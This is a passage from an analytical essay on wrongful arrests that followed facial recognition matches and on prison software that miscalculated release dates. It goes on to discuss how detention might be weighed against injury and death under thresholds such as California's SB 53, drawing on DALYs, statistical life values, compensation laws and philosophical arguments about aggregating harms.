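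A facial recognition search can produce convincing candidates even if the right person isn't in the database. Suppose the software wrongly accepts one comparison in a million. If it searches 10 million faces for someone who isn't there, it will produce about ten false matches, all of them strangers who look unusually like the suspect.

This resemblance makes the next step, a photo lineup, less reliable. Officers often show a witness the lead's photo beside five others. A witness guessing at random would pick an innocent lead one time in six, but a lead whom software chose for looking like the culprit is much more likely to be picked. Phil Mayor, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, calls the result "a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Yu and Wessler, who work for the national ACLU, attribute the wrongful arrests of at least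 seven people to lineups of this kind. In other cases, an officer simply compared the two photos and thought they looked alike.

### Two arrests in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the Michigan State Police had run a blurry still from the shop's video through facial recognition software, which returned an expired driving licence photo of Williams. Detroit officers put him in a photo lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the same video.

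The contractor's choice therefore added almost no new evidence. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that police collected no fingerprints or DNA and took no statements from people who had been in the shop. It says Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft.

Williams spent 30 hours in a dirty, overcrowded cell. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the police later called their own work "shoddy". Detroit paid him $300,000 in 2024, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

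Police arrested the wrong woman, Porcha Woodruff, even though two people had reviewed the facial recognition lead. A man had reported an armed carjacking in January 2023 and said that a woman he had spent the evening with was involved. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), police searched with a low-quality image of a woman whose hat hid her forehead and eyebrows. The software returned 73 candidates, from which an analyst chose Woodruff. A second analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it, but the court record contained no evidence of how the first analyst had made it.

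The victim then picked Woodruff's photo, an eight-year-old mugshot, from a lineup. Detective LaShauntia Oliver requested a warrant, and a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it. The later approvals relied largely on the lineup, which in turn relied on the face recognition search, so they were not fully independent checks. Police also had a lead that didn't depend on face recognition. A man they had caught driving the stolen car said the woman was a Facebook friend called Trinidad.

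Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. Oliver immediately saw that Woodruff was the wrong woman, since the suspect had not been visibly pregnant. But Oliver believed she could not disregard a valid warrant, and she failed to reach the prosecutor that day. Woodruff had contractions in custody. She was released ten hours after her arrest, according to SAN's *Judge dismisses claim after facial recognition led to wrongful arrest*, and then went to hospital. The charges remained in place for another 19 days.

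Woodruff sued and lost. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled in August 2025 that Woodruff had not shown that Oliver lacked probable cause (reasonable grounds) for it. A valid warrant is generally a complete defence unless the officer lied or recklessly left out something important. Levy found the ACLU's criticism of face recognition compelling but did not rule on it, because Woodruff's side had declined to adopt that argument. She said Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, since officers had no warning from earlier cases against relying on the technology in this way. Woodruff's lawyer told Michigan Public (2025) that they planned to appeal.

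Woodruff's case shows that police can arrest an innocent person without breaking the law, as long as each official reasonably trusts the one before. Defenders of narrow AI laws can therefore only partly rely on the argument that ordinary law already deals with false arrests.

### Months in jail

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota, spent far longer in custody. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw thousands of dollars from banks. According to Privacy Guides' *Grandma Wrongly Arrested Due to Facial Recognition Software Finally Released* (2026), the facial recognition search used software from Clearview AI, and officers arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025.

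According to Lipps's lawsuit, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the search using the photo on the fake card. The software matched it to one of Lipps's social media pictures. Searching with that photo was risky because, if the thief had put someone else's picture on the card, even a correct match would have led police to an innocent person. The lawsuit also says Lipps differed from the woman in the banks' video in build, facial features and tattoos.

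Lipps left jail on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest, once bank records had shown she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The false match may not account for all 163 days, because Tennessee spent part of that time dealing with her alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. A court in North Dakota then set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay. She says she lost her home, her car and other belongings, and went without her medicines and dentures in jail. The Jerusalem Post reports that prosecutors dismissed the charges "without prejudice", so they could bring them again.

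Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, first said his department had used the right safeguards. A week later, in March 2026, he apologised and announced new limits on face recognition, according to MPR News (2026). Lipps sued the city and its detective for $10 million in September. The city has since denied her allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to the local radio station Electric 94.9 (*Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit*, 2026).

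At least two people spent longer in jail than Lipps. Kimberlee Williams, who is from Oklahoma, spent six months in custody in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search with unidentified face recognition software and replied with her name. The investigator told one county's police that face recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, which made the software's match look like a human identification. Williams lost her job, and the jail released her in December without a phone or money, more than a thousand miles from home.

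Christopher Gatlin's detention in the St Louis area was the longest. Police arrested him in August 2021 over an assault at a train station. Murdock (2025), in *AI Falsely Matched His Face To A Suspect’s*, says he spent 16 months in jail, while The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged* reports 17. The victim had a brain injury and a fading memory, and Murdock says police pushed him into choosing Gatlin from a lineup eight months after the attack.

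Payments bear little relation to time in custody. Robert Williams received $300,000 after 30 hours in custody. Randal Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested on a Louisiana warrant, received $200,000 after nearly a week (Biometric Update, *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*). Michael Oliver, another man wrongly arrested in Detroit, received $110,000 (Kamani, 2026, *Oliver v. City of Detroit*). Woodruff's suit ended without an award.

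### Why nobody knows the true number

In January 2025 *The Washington Post* identified eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after face recognition searches. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) summarises the investigation. Police had not checked alibis in six of the cases and had not collected key evidence in five. In 2026 Yu and Wessler listed 14 known wrongful arrests, including those of Lipps and Kimberlee Williams.

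The increase in known wrongful arrests from eight to 14 doesn't show how fast the errors are becoming more common, because some of the newly known arrests had happened years earlier. Kimberlee Williams, for example, was arrested in 2021, before most of the others on the list.

Many other cases may never become public. Most police departments don't have to report their searches, and few keep good records. Prosecutors often don't have to tell defendants about a search, because police treat the match as a lead and don't present it in court. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail may never learn that a software match led to the arrest.

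The Post's records suggest that the practice behind these arrests is common. Biometric Update reports that 15 of the 23 departments with detailed records had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Another 17 departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate matches. Some of the people arrested may have been guilty, so these figures don't give an error rate.

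Seven of the eight people the Post counted were Black. Lazzaro cites a 2019 federal study of 189 algorithms, which found that Black and Asian people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Algorithms have improved since then, but Black people's faces also appear more often in mugshot databases, which exposes them to more searches however accurate the software is.

### The Detroit settlement and the case for the technology

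Robert Williams's settlement, which took effect in June 2024, addresses the main weaknesses in the police work that led to his arrest and Woodruff's. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a result followed directly by a lineup. Before holding such a lineup, they must have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. Officers must be trained in the technology's risks, and defence lawyers must be told when police have used it.

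The department must also audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the court can enforce the agreement for four years. The audit may matter more than the payment to Williams, because it could find people who never knew they had grounds to complain.

After Woodruff sued, Detroit's police defended the software and blamed the lineup and the detective, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. They are partly right that the fault lies in how officers use it. Officers might have prevented the arrests by checking Williams's movements and visiting Woodruff's home. A search can also give police a name when they have no other lead, and witnesses picked out innocent people long before police used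 facial recognition. If officers treat the name as a tip and investigate properly, the technology could help solve crimes without adding many wrongful arrests.

But the department had made the same promise before. It says that after Williams's arrest it required three sign-offs for each match and allowed matches to be used only as tips. Three people had approved the lead on Woodruff. The settlement's requirement for outside evidence is stronger because it doesn't depend on how carefully anyone compares two faces.

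Few places have such a rule. Indiana has passed a similar law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition. Lazzaro notes that some officers get around bans by asking another department to run the search, and that Virginia and New Orleans have reversed their bans.

Federal immigration officers can make an arrest even sooner after a face recognition match. ICE's Mobile Fortify app lets an officer photograph someone in the street and compare the face with government records within moments, with no lineup or warrant before an arrest. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as "definitive" and told his committee that officers could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. In January 2026, 404 Media reported court testimony that the app had given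 two different names for one detained woman, at least one of which must have been wrong. A single case can't show how often the app fails, but an officer who can disregard a birth certificate is unlikely to notice when it does.

### Two prison systems that got release dates wrong

Prison software can keep lawfully convicted people in custody past their release dates. After a change in the law, software in two American states miscalculated release dates, making them too late in one state and too early in the other.

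Washington State introduced an error when it reprogrammed its software after a 2002 court ruling on credit for good behaviour. Some prisoners have extra time added to their sentences, for using a gun for example, and the software shortened that time for good behaviour when it shouldn't have. In December 2012 a victim's family worked out that the prison was about to release an attacker too soon and alerted officials. The corrections department repeatedly postponed the repair for three years, until Governor Jay Inslee announced the problem in December 2015.

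By then the state had released as many as 3,200 people early, typically by about seven weeks. At least two people died as a result of crimes by men who should still have been in prison. One man shot Ceasar Medina, a 17-year-old, in May 2015, and the other crashed a car that November, killing his passenger, Lindsay Hill.

Arizona passed a law in 2019 that let some people with drug convictions earn extra credits toward earlier release by completing a programme. In February 2021 KJZZ, a public radio station in Phoenix, reported that the prison department's new software could not calculate these credits. Employees who spoke anonymously said that hundreds of people were still in prison after they should have been released, and that staff had warned managers about the problem since 2019. The department acknowledged the software's limits but said its staff were calculating the credits by hand.

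| | Washington | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Released people too early | Reportedly held people too long |
| People affected | Up to 3,200 | Hundreds, according to employees |
| Start of the problem | 2002 | 2019 |
| Officials learned of it | 2012 | 2019, according to employees |
| Public learned of it | 2015 | 2021 |
| Official response | Hand checks before release, outside investigators, and the prison chief's resignation | Calculations by hand |
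| Press attention | National news after the governor's announcement | A local radio investigation, then mainly technology news sites |

Washington's error got the larger response, and the deaths are an obvious reason. Each early release also creates a risk for people outside prison, who can complain to a newspaper or a governor. A prisoner who stays too long is both the main victim and the main witness, and officials, who hear many prisoners dispute their release dates, may assume the computer is right.

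These two cases illustrate that pattern but can't prove it. Washington's error affected more people and lasted longer, and the governor confirmed it, while Arizona's department never accepted the employees' account in full. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap in attention. Danger to the public also doesn't guarantee a quick repair, since Washington officials knew about the error for three years before they fixed it.

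### Harm that never happens all at once

None of these errors would meet a threshold based on a single incident, such as the one in California's SB 53. The known false matches led to 14 arrests in many different places over more than six years. Six of the people arrested (Gatlin, Lipps, Reid, Woodruff and the two Williamses) spent a combined total of well over two years in custody, but no single arrest comes close to a mass-casualty threshold. The two deaths in Washington were also separate incidents, six months apart.

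Adding detention to the list of harms wouldn't be enough, because each victim's detention would still be counted separately. Suppose Washington's software had kept 3,200 people in prison seven weeks too long instead of releasing them seven weeks early. They would have lost about 430 years of freedom in total, but no single day's events would have looked like a disaster.

A rule could instead treat all harm from one fault as one incident. That would work well for prison software, where the same faulty calculation affects everyone and officials can search for it in their records. It would work less well for face recognition, because the 14 arrests involved different police forces, databases and search tools, and officers' failure to investigate contributed to many of them. A regulator looking for one faulty program might count the arrests as 14 small incidents.

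Regular counts would suit those cases better. Police forces could publish how many searches they run, how many lead to arrests, and how many of those arrests turn out to be mistakes. As with ICE's release rates, the figures would need to be national. They would still miss innocent people who never clear their names. But they would include the number of searches, which both the police and their critics need to judge how dangerous the technology is.

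## Putting injury, detention and death on one scale

Regular counts would show how many people software errors put in jail or keep there, but not how bad those errors are compared with a death. Washington's early releases led to at least two deaths. An equally large error in the other direction would have kept prisoners locked up for about 430 extra years in total. To decide which is worse, someone has to judge how many years in prison are as bad as one death. Health researchers measure such losses in years of healthy life, and economists in money. A few legal scholars have asked people which harm they would choose.

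### Years of healthy life

A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one year of healthy life lost to early death or to living in worse health. The formula is:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × the condition's disability weight)

The weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Someone who lives ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 loses two DALYs, the same as someone who dies two years early.

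The best-known weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm from hundreds of diseases and injuries. *An analysis of the global, regional, and national burden of blindness*, for example, uses the study's data on vision loss in 204 countries and territories. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon and colleagues, 2015) gives blindness in both eyes a weight of 0.187 and blindness in one eye 0.017, and the study has kept these values in later rounds.

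The weights are based on surveys of about 60,000 people. Most questions described two people in plain language and asked which was healthier. Others put the answers on the same scale as death by asking, for instance, whether it would be better to save 1,000 people from dying or a larger number from an illness.

By these weights, a protester who goes blind in both eyes and lives another 50 years loses about 9.4 DALYs, while one who loses a single eye loses 0.85. If a death takes away 40 years of life, it equals 47 people each losing an eye. That seems to understate the harm of an injury that can end a career. One reason is that survey respondents read only about a person who is blind in one eye and has trouble judging distances. A full assessment of the injured protesters in Chile would have to add the separate weights for depression and disfigurement.

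Detention has no disability weight, because the surveys were about health and a prisoner can be healthy. A DALY count for a prison would include tuberculosis, depression, injuries from beatings and early deaths, but not the confinement itself. Anyone who wants to include confinement has to make up a weight, though the weights for other conditions offer some guidance, such as 0.133 for a moderate anxiety disorder and 0.396 for a moderate episode of depression.

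### What governments and defendants pay for freedom

American agencies often convert deaths into money when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

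The department also values injuries as fractions of a death, and a "serious" injury counts as about a tenth of one. California's SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, which gives it about ten times the department's weight, unless "serious" means something worse in the law.

A year of liberty has no standard value. The nearest thing is what governments pay people they have wrongly imprisoned. The U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* allows federal courts to award up to $50,000 for each 12 months in prison, or $100,000 if the person was unjustly sentenced to death. Before 2004, the limit was $5,000 in total. Prices have risen by more than two thirds since Congress set the current figures. The *Justice for Exonerees Act*, a bill from the previous Congress, would have raised the $50,000 limit to $70,000 and linked it to inflation.

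State compensation for wrongful imprisonment varies widely. The National Registry of Exonerations' *Compensation Statutes* (2024) lists $140 a day in California, or about $51,000 a year, and nothing in Arizona, Georgia and Kentucky as of December 2024. In July 2026, Illinois began allowing up to $50,000 a year, according to Witter's *Exonoree restitution law expanded* (2026). The District of Columbia pays $200,000 a year, which its victim services office describes as payment "for the physical injury of wrongful conviction and incarceration" (OVSJG's *Claims for Compensation for Unjust Conviction and Imprisonment*). If California's courts read "serious injury" in that way, SB 53 would count wrongful imprisonment, but the District may have chosen its wording more for tax reasons than to describe the harm.

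Some states also limit the total, so each extra year in prison is worth less. Massachusetts pays at most $1 million, so a person who served 41 years would get less than $25,000 for each year. A bill the state Senate passed in November would replace the limit with $115,000 a year, as Quemere (2026) reports in *Mass. Senate passes bill to increase compensation for victims of wrongful convictions*. In Louisiana, Elvis Brooks spent 42 years in prison before a court threw out his conviction. He can get at most $480,000, or about $11,400 for each year, but has received nothing because the attorney general still says he is guilty, as Webster (2026) reports in *He’s Eligible for Up to $480,000 After Being Wrongly Imprisoned*.

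These amounts depend on state budgets and politics as well as on how bad prison is. The laws also exclude most people harmed by the errors and policies in the American cases, because they compensate people for wrongful convictions. Neither Angela Lipps nor Porcha Woodruff was ever convicted. Indiana does not pay for time in jail before trial, even when the person was later convicted and exonerated.

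The laws do, however, compensate people for restrictions short of prison. The District pays $40,000 for each year that a wrongly convicted person spent on parole, on probation or on a sex offender register, a fifth of its rate for prison. Colorado pays $25,000 for such a year, a bit over a third of its $70,000 rate for prison. The Massachusetts bill would pay half its prison rate. These legislatures have therefore treated a year under supervision as a substantial fraction of a year in prison. Parole somewhat resembles life inside Xinjiang's virtual fences, because people on parole must obey rules about where they go and may return to prison for breaking them.

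Defendants' own payments suggest a much lower value. *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (Abrams and Rohlfs, 2011) used data from a randomised bail experiment in Philadelphia to estimate that a typical felony defendant would pay about $1,000 for 90 days of freedom, which is $11 a day or roughly $4,100 a year. Real payments are in one way better evidence than survey answers, but a defendant with only $1,000 can't offer more, however much they dread jail, so the estimate partly reflects how poor the defendants were.

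It also covers only what freedom is worth to the defendant. Besides the loss of freedom, *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2017) lists four losses from jailing people before trial: wrongful convictions, later consequences for the detainee, harm to families and communities, and the cost of running the jail.

### Choosing between jail and a crime

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked, without using money to compare harms, how dangerous an arrested person must be to justify jailing them before trial. The US Supreme Court allows such detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty, but has not said how to weigh one against the other.

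Stevenson explains the design in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a University of Virginia School of Law podcast. Online survey respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and a burglary. If they preferred the month in jail, they next chose between a year in jail and the burglary. After a few choices, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. They did the same for robbery and serious assault. All the questions were about the respondents themselves, because the researchers expected people to care less about a stranger in jail, who they might assume had done something wrong.

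The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. The answers were similar across race, gender and class. The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, by Mayson and Stevenson, adds that nearly a third of the sample said they or a loved one had been incarcerated, and another third said the same about being the victim of a crime. The median answers in both groups were almost the same as in the whole sample. This makes it less likely that respondents simply had an exaggerated idea of jail, although having a loved one incarcerated is different from being incarcerated oneself.

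If these answers are right, predictions of crime seldom justify detention. Of the people a common risk tool rated most dangerous, 2.5 percent were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. Officials would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence, and by the median answer this would do as much harm as 40 serious assaults. Stevenson and Mayson did not study immigration detention, but the same reasoning would make it very hard to justify holding people ICE's tool rated low for danger, unless they posed a serious risk of missing hearings.

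In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson, Mayson, Bambauer and Roth accept that the method has weaknesses. People may not imagine jail or a crime accurately, and the survey ignores harm to families and neighbours. It is also unclear whose answers should count. Bambauer and Roth (2021) had independently developed a similar survey to test whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm from crimes. They found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, whereas Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference by gender.

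Multiplying the answers creates a further problem. Stevenson says that a month in jail would have to prevent 30 burglaries, 10 robberies or one serious assault. The first two figures are based on the assumption that the thirtieth day in jail is as bad as the first. It could be easier, because the shock has worn off, or harder, because by then the prisoner has lost a job and a flat. The same uncertainty affects any attempt to estimate the harm of twelve months in jail from the harm of one.

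The survey also doesn't directly compare jail with death. It left out murder because "most everyone would agree to a lifetime" in jail to avoid being murdered, as quoted in *PRETRIAL DETENTION and the VALUE OF LIBERTY*, a magazine summary of the survey article. This answer makes sense for someone who would otherwise die, since they would still be alive in jail. But it doesn't help a regulator who has to compare one person's death with a year in jail for each of many others.

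### A worked conversion

In one week of June 2017, officials in southern Xinjiang sent 15,683 people to camps after software flagged them, according to the leaked bulletin. These detentions can be compared with deaths by assuming that each person was held for exactly one year and that each death takes away 40 years of life. The bulletin doesn't record how long anyone was held, and someone who dies young loses more than 40 years.

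The number of "death-equivalents" is then 15,683 times the detention weight, divided by 40. A weight of 0.1 gives about 39, and 0.3 gives about 118. A weight of about 0.13, almost exactly the weight for a moderate anxiety disorder, gives 50, the number in SB 53. On these assumptions, a person who thinks a year in a camp is at least as bad as a year with moderate anxiety should consider that week's detentions at least as grave as 50 deaths.

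The weight needed to reach 50 also depends on the other assumptions. It rises to 0.19 if a death counts as 60 lost years instead of 40, and falls to about 0.04 if each person was held for three years.

Converting the years to money gives an even wider range. The table multiplies 15,683 years by several of the rates above, then divides each total by $14.2 million to express it in deaths. The rates come from different years, and the table doesn't correct for inflation.

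| Value of one year | Total | Deaths of equal value |
|---|---|---|
| About $4,100 (Abrams and Rohlfs) | $64 million | 4 to 5 |
| $50,000 (federal limit) | $784 million | 55 |
| $70,000 (proposed federal limit) | $1.1 billion | 77 |
| $115,000 (Massachusetts bill) | $1.8 billion | 127 |
| $200,000 (District of Columbia) | $3.1 billion | 221 |

At the current federal limit, the total is worth more than 50 deaths but less than $1 billion. It can fall between SB 53's two thresholds because the government values a life at $14.2 million, so 50 deaths come to only $710 million.

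SB 53 makes no such conversion, so the calculation shows only what the result might be under a rule that counted detention. The highest rate in the table is nearly fifty times the lowest, so the result depends largely on the choice of rate.

The survey can also supply a weight, but only with one more assumption. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, and every month is equally bad, then a year in jail is as bad as twelve serious assaults. The weight then exceeds 0.13 if the victim of a serious assault loses more than about four days of healthy life, as most victims surely do. If the victim loses a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, the weight is 1.2, which would make a year in jail worse than losing a year of life. Some prisoners may indeed prefer to lose the year. But a weight that high is also a reason to doubt that a year in jail is twelve times as bad as a month.

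### Whose judgement the weights reflect

The disability weight for blindness depends heavily on who is asked and what they are asked. In the early rounds of the Global Burden of Disease study, panels of health professionals set it at about 0.6. In the 2010 round, researchers asked members of the public which of two people was healthier, and the weight fell to 0.195. Under the earlier weight, two people who each go blind for 40 years together lose more than one person who dies 40 years early, while under the later weight it takes six blind people to exceed that loss.

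A weight for detention would be at least as unstable. Former detainees, police officers and online survey respondents in another country might weigh detention very differently, and the people with the most relevant experience of Xinjiang's camps mostly can't speak freely. Conditions in detention also vary too much for a single weight. A year in an overcrowded cell where guards torture people is far worse than a year in a clean prison with family visits.

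People also adapt to disability. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with serious disabilities for *The disability paradox*, and 54 percent described their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders tend to expect much less. If the public overestimates how bad blindness is, a weight for blindness based on public opinion will be too high.

But a prisoner's adaptation doesn't always mean that the harm was small. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that deprived people may report being content because they have learned to want little. Alim, the former detainee who stopped going to shopping malls and internet cafes after alarms went off, might eventually have said that he liked staying at home. It would be wrong to count that as a reduction in the harm. Adaptation is a good reason to ask people who have experienced the harm, and to ask them what they can do as well as how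 they feel.

Many disability scholars object to ranking lives by health. The earliest weights came partly from asking experts to choose between extending the lives of healthy people and extending those of disabled people. Arnesen and Nord (1999) criticised this exercise in *The value of DALY life* because it assumed that disabled people's lives were worth less. The later surveys dropped such questions, and the study's researchers say that the weights measure loss of health, not the value of a person. This answers part of the objection, but a government could still use the weights to decide whose treatment to fund, which many disabled people fear.

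The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further in *The Minority Body* (2016), arguing that being disabled makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. On this view, the weight for living with one eye might be zero, but it would still be wrong to shoot someone's eye out. The victim suffers pain, has to adapt to a change they never chose, and has been attacked. A DALY count includes little of this because it measures the condition a person ends up in, not how it came about. An eye lost to a police pellet therefore counts the same as an eye lost to disease.

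### Whether many smaller harms add up to a death

Even with perfect weights, adding up the harms to 15,683 people might be a mistake. The philosopher John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that nobody experiences such a total. In his best-known example, one person needs all of a scarce drug to survive, while five others need a fifth of it each. Taurek denied that the drug's owner had to save the five, and said he would flip a coin to give each person an equal chance. If five deaths are no worse than one from any person's point of view, there is even less reason to think thousands of detentions amount to 50 deaths.

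Few philosophers go as far as Taurek, but many share some of his doubts. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician named Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks under fallen equipment at a television station. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match watched by millions. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue Jones however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint that comes close to his, and the viewers' complaints should not be added together.

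Alastair Norcross defended adding up harms across people in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Suppose one death is less bad than some number of slightly lesser injuries, one of those injuries is less bad than some number of slightly milder ones, and so on until the injuries are mild headaches. If "worse than" holds across the whole chain, some huge number of headaches is worse than a death. Norcross also pointed out that people already make such trades. Most people accept the deaths that a lower national speed limit would prevent in order to save a little time on each journey.

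The speed limit example is weaker support than it appears, because every driver accepts a tiny risk in exchange for faster travel, so the policy might be in each person's interest before anyone knows who will be hurt. A Uyghur farmer gained nothing comparable from a programme that could send him to a camp. But the argument from a chain of small steps is hard to reject without saying that, at some point, no number of injuries of one kind could outweigh a single injury that is only slightly worse.

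Scanlon's view is more compatible with the worked example than the case of Jones suggests. He allows that a lesser harm may count against a death if it is serious enough, and mentions blindness and total paralysis. A year in a camp seems serious enough to count, while a two-minute delay at a checkpoint doesn't. A month in an American jail is closer to the threshold. A regulator who accepted this view could add up only detentions above some minimum length.

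Taurek's and Scanlon's examples are also about whom to save when saving one person means abandoning others, whereas California can require reports about wrongful detention without letting anyone die. The question for a reporting rule is whether an event is bad enough to need attention, and SB 53 already adds harms across people to answer it. Under the law, 51 serious injuries can count as a catastrophe although none of them would alone. A legislator who accepts this can't object to counting detentions together just because it adds harms across people, though they may still think that a year of detention is too unlike an injury to include.

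### Fear and political freedom

Surveillance is harder to add up than detention because it affects so many people slightly, and because some of the harm may be to the group rather than to any one person. About 11.6 million Uyghurs lived in Xinjiang at the 2020 census. If a year under surveillance had a weight of only 0.003, the Global Burden of Disease study's weight for mild vision loss, the total would be about 35,000 years of healthy life, or 870 deaths at 40 years each. That is far more than the total for a week of mass detention in the worked example, even at a weight of 0.3. But nobody has measured the weight for surveillance, and an error of a few thousandths would change the result by hundreds of deaths. Scanlon's objection is also strongest here, if the harm to each person is that small.

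For many of them it wasn't small, and an average hides the difference between a farmer whom the police seldom stopped and a woman who no longer dared to phone her sister. Researchers could at least ask people to weigh such harms. The four legal scholars who compared jail with crime suggest using their method on surveillance before arrest, and others have already applied it to police stops, involuntary hospital treatment and false accusations. BFHU's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* (2025) describes a study in which economists led by Ori Heffetz surveyed 896 Americans about trade-offs between things such as health and family, income and dignity, or convenience and rights. Most people can evidently answer such questions when researchers put them clearly.

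These surveys measure what each person would give up for their own sake, but political freedom depends partly on what other people can do. If everybody in a town stops criticising officials, each resident loses a chance to speak, and the town also loses its means of finding out that an official is corrupt or that other people are angry too. The loss can also be sudden. The first hundred cameras may change little, but the next hundred may make it impossible to organise a protest. Multiplying an individual weight by the population can't represent either effect. An assessor would have to describe them separately, for instance by recording whether newspapers, mosques or opposition groups could still operate.

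### When no weight becomes a weight of zero

Anyone convinced by these objections may prefer to give detention no weight, but the decision still has to be made, and it will then be based only on the harms that have numbers.

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying that its estimates had been too uncertain. It still calculated the cost to industry, at least in the power plant rule that introduced the change, according to *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (Borunda, 2026). Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, objected that benefits without a number are easier to ignore, and that assuming no harm "doesn't mean there is no harm".

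The EPA's press secretary, Brigit Hirsch, replied that leaving out a dollar figure "DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing" the effect on health (Carrier Management, 2026). She is right in principle, and other EPA rules have described uncertain health benefits in words. But officials who compare a precise cost with a written description can give the description as little weight as they like. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) is a telling criticism because its writer thinks the EPA used to exaggerate these benefits, yet still concludes that the agency can't fix the problem by removing them "from the scale altogether".

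A court can enforce an outright ban on arbitrary detention without deciding how many detentions equal a death. But in a rule with a numerical threshold, any harm without a weight adds nothing to the total. SB 53 therefore gives a wrongful month in jail a weight of zero, although its drafters may never have thought of it that way.

A regulator also doesn't need an exact weight, because some conclusions hold across a wide range. In the example of police wrongly jailing a thousand people for a month, those people lose 82 years in total. Even at a weight of 1, that equals only about two deaths, so no ordinary weight would bring the case near a threshold of 50 deaths. It would equal one death at a weight of about 0.49, somewhat above the weight for moderate depression. The week in Xinjiang passes the threshold at any weight above 0.13, if people were held for a year. A regulator could therefore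 publish how many people were detained and for how long, show the result for a low and a high weight, and argue about the exact weight only when the two results lead to different decisions.

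## Rating severity by rights and by kind of harm

Even a range of weights puts detention, injury and death on one scale. Some older methods avoid this by judging a harm on several separate questions, and others by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm. The European Union's AI law similarly treats a breach of people's rights as a kind of harm in itself.

### Scale, scope and remedy

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are the main international standard for what companies owe the people their business affects. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously, according to the interpretive guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011), but they are not a treaty. A company should judge the severity of a harm by its "scale, scope and irremediable character", according to the official commentary, which Shift's *Pillar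 2* reproduces.

Scale is how grave the harm is for the person who suffers it, and scope is how many people suffer it. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. A death is as grave and as irremediable as a harm can be, but none of the criteria requires a death.

A harm can be severe on one criterion alone, so a company doesn't have to combine criteria to rate it as severe. If the company can't deal with every harm at once, it should start with the most severe ones and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. Small companies can cause severe harm too, and under the commentary their measures should be proportionate to its severity.

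However, the principles treat severity as relative to the other harms that the same company has found. This helps the company rank those harms, but it doesn't give legislators a threshold for how bad a harm must be before a law applies.

### Grading crimes by the victim's standard of living

Criminal lawyers need an absolute scale, because a judge has to decide whether a burglary deserves more punishment than an assault. In *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, von Hirsch argues that the seriousness of an offence should determine the sentence. In 1991 he and Nils Jareborg proposed a way to grade the harm component of seriousness, leaving the offender's culpability for a separate step.

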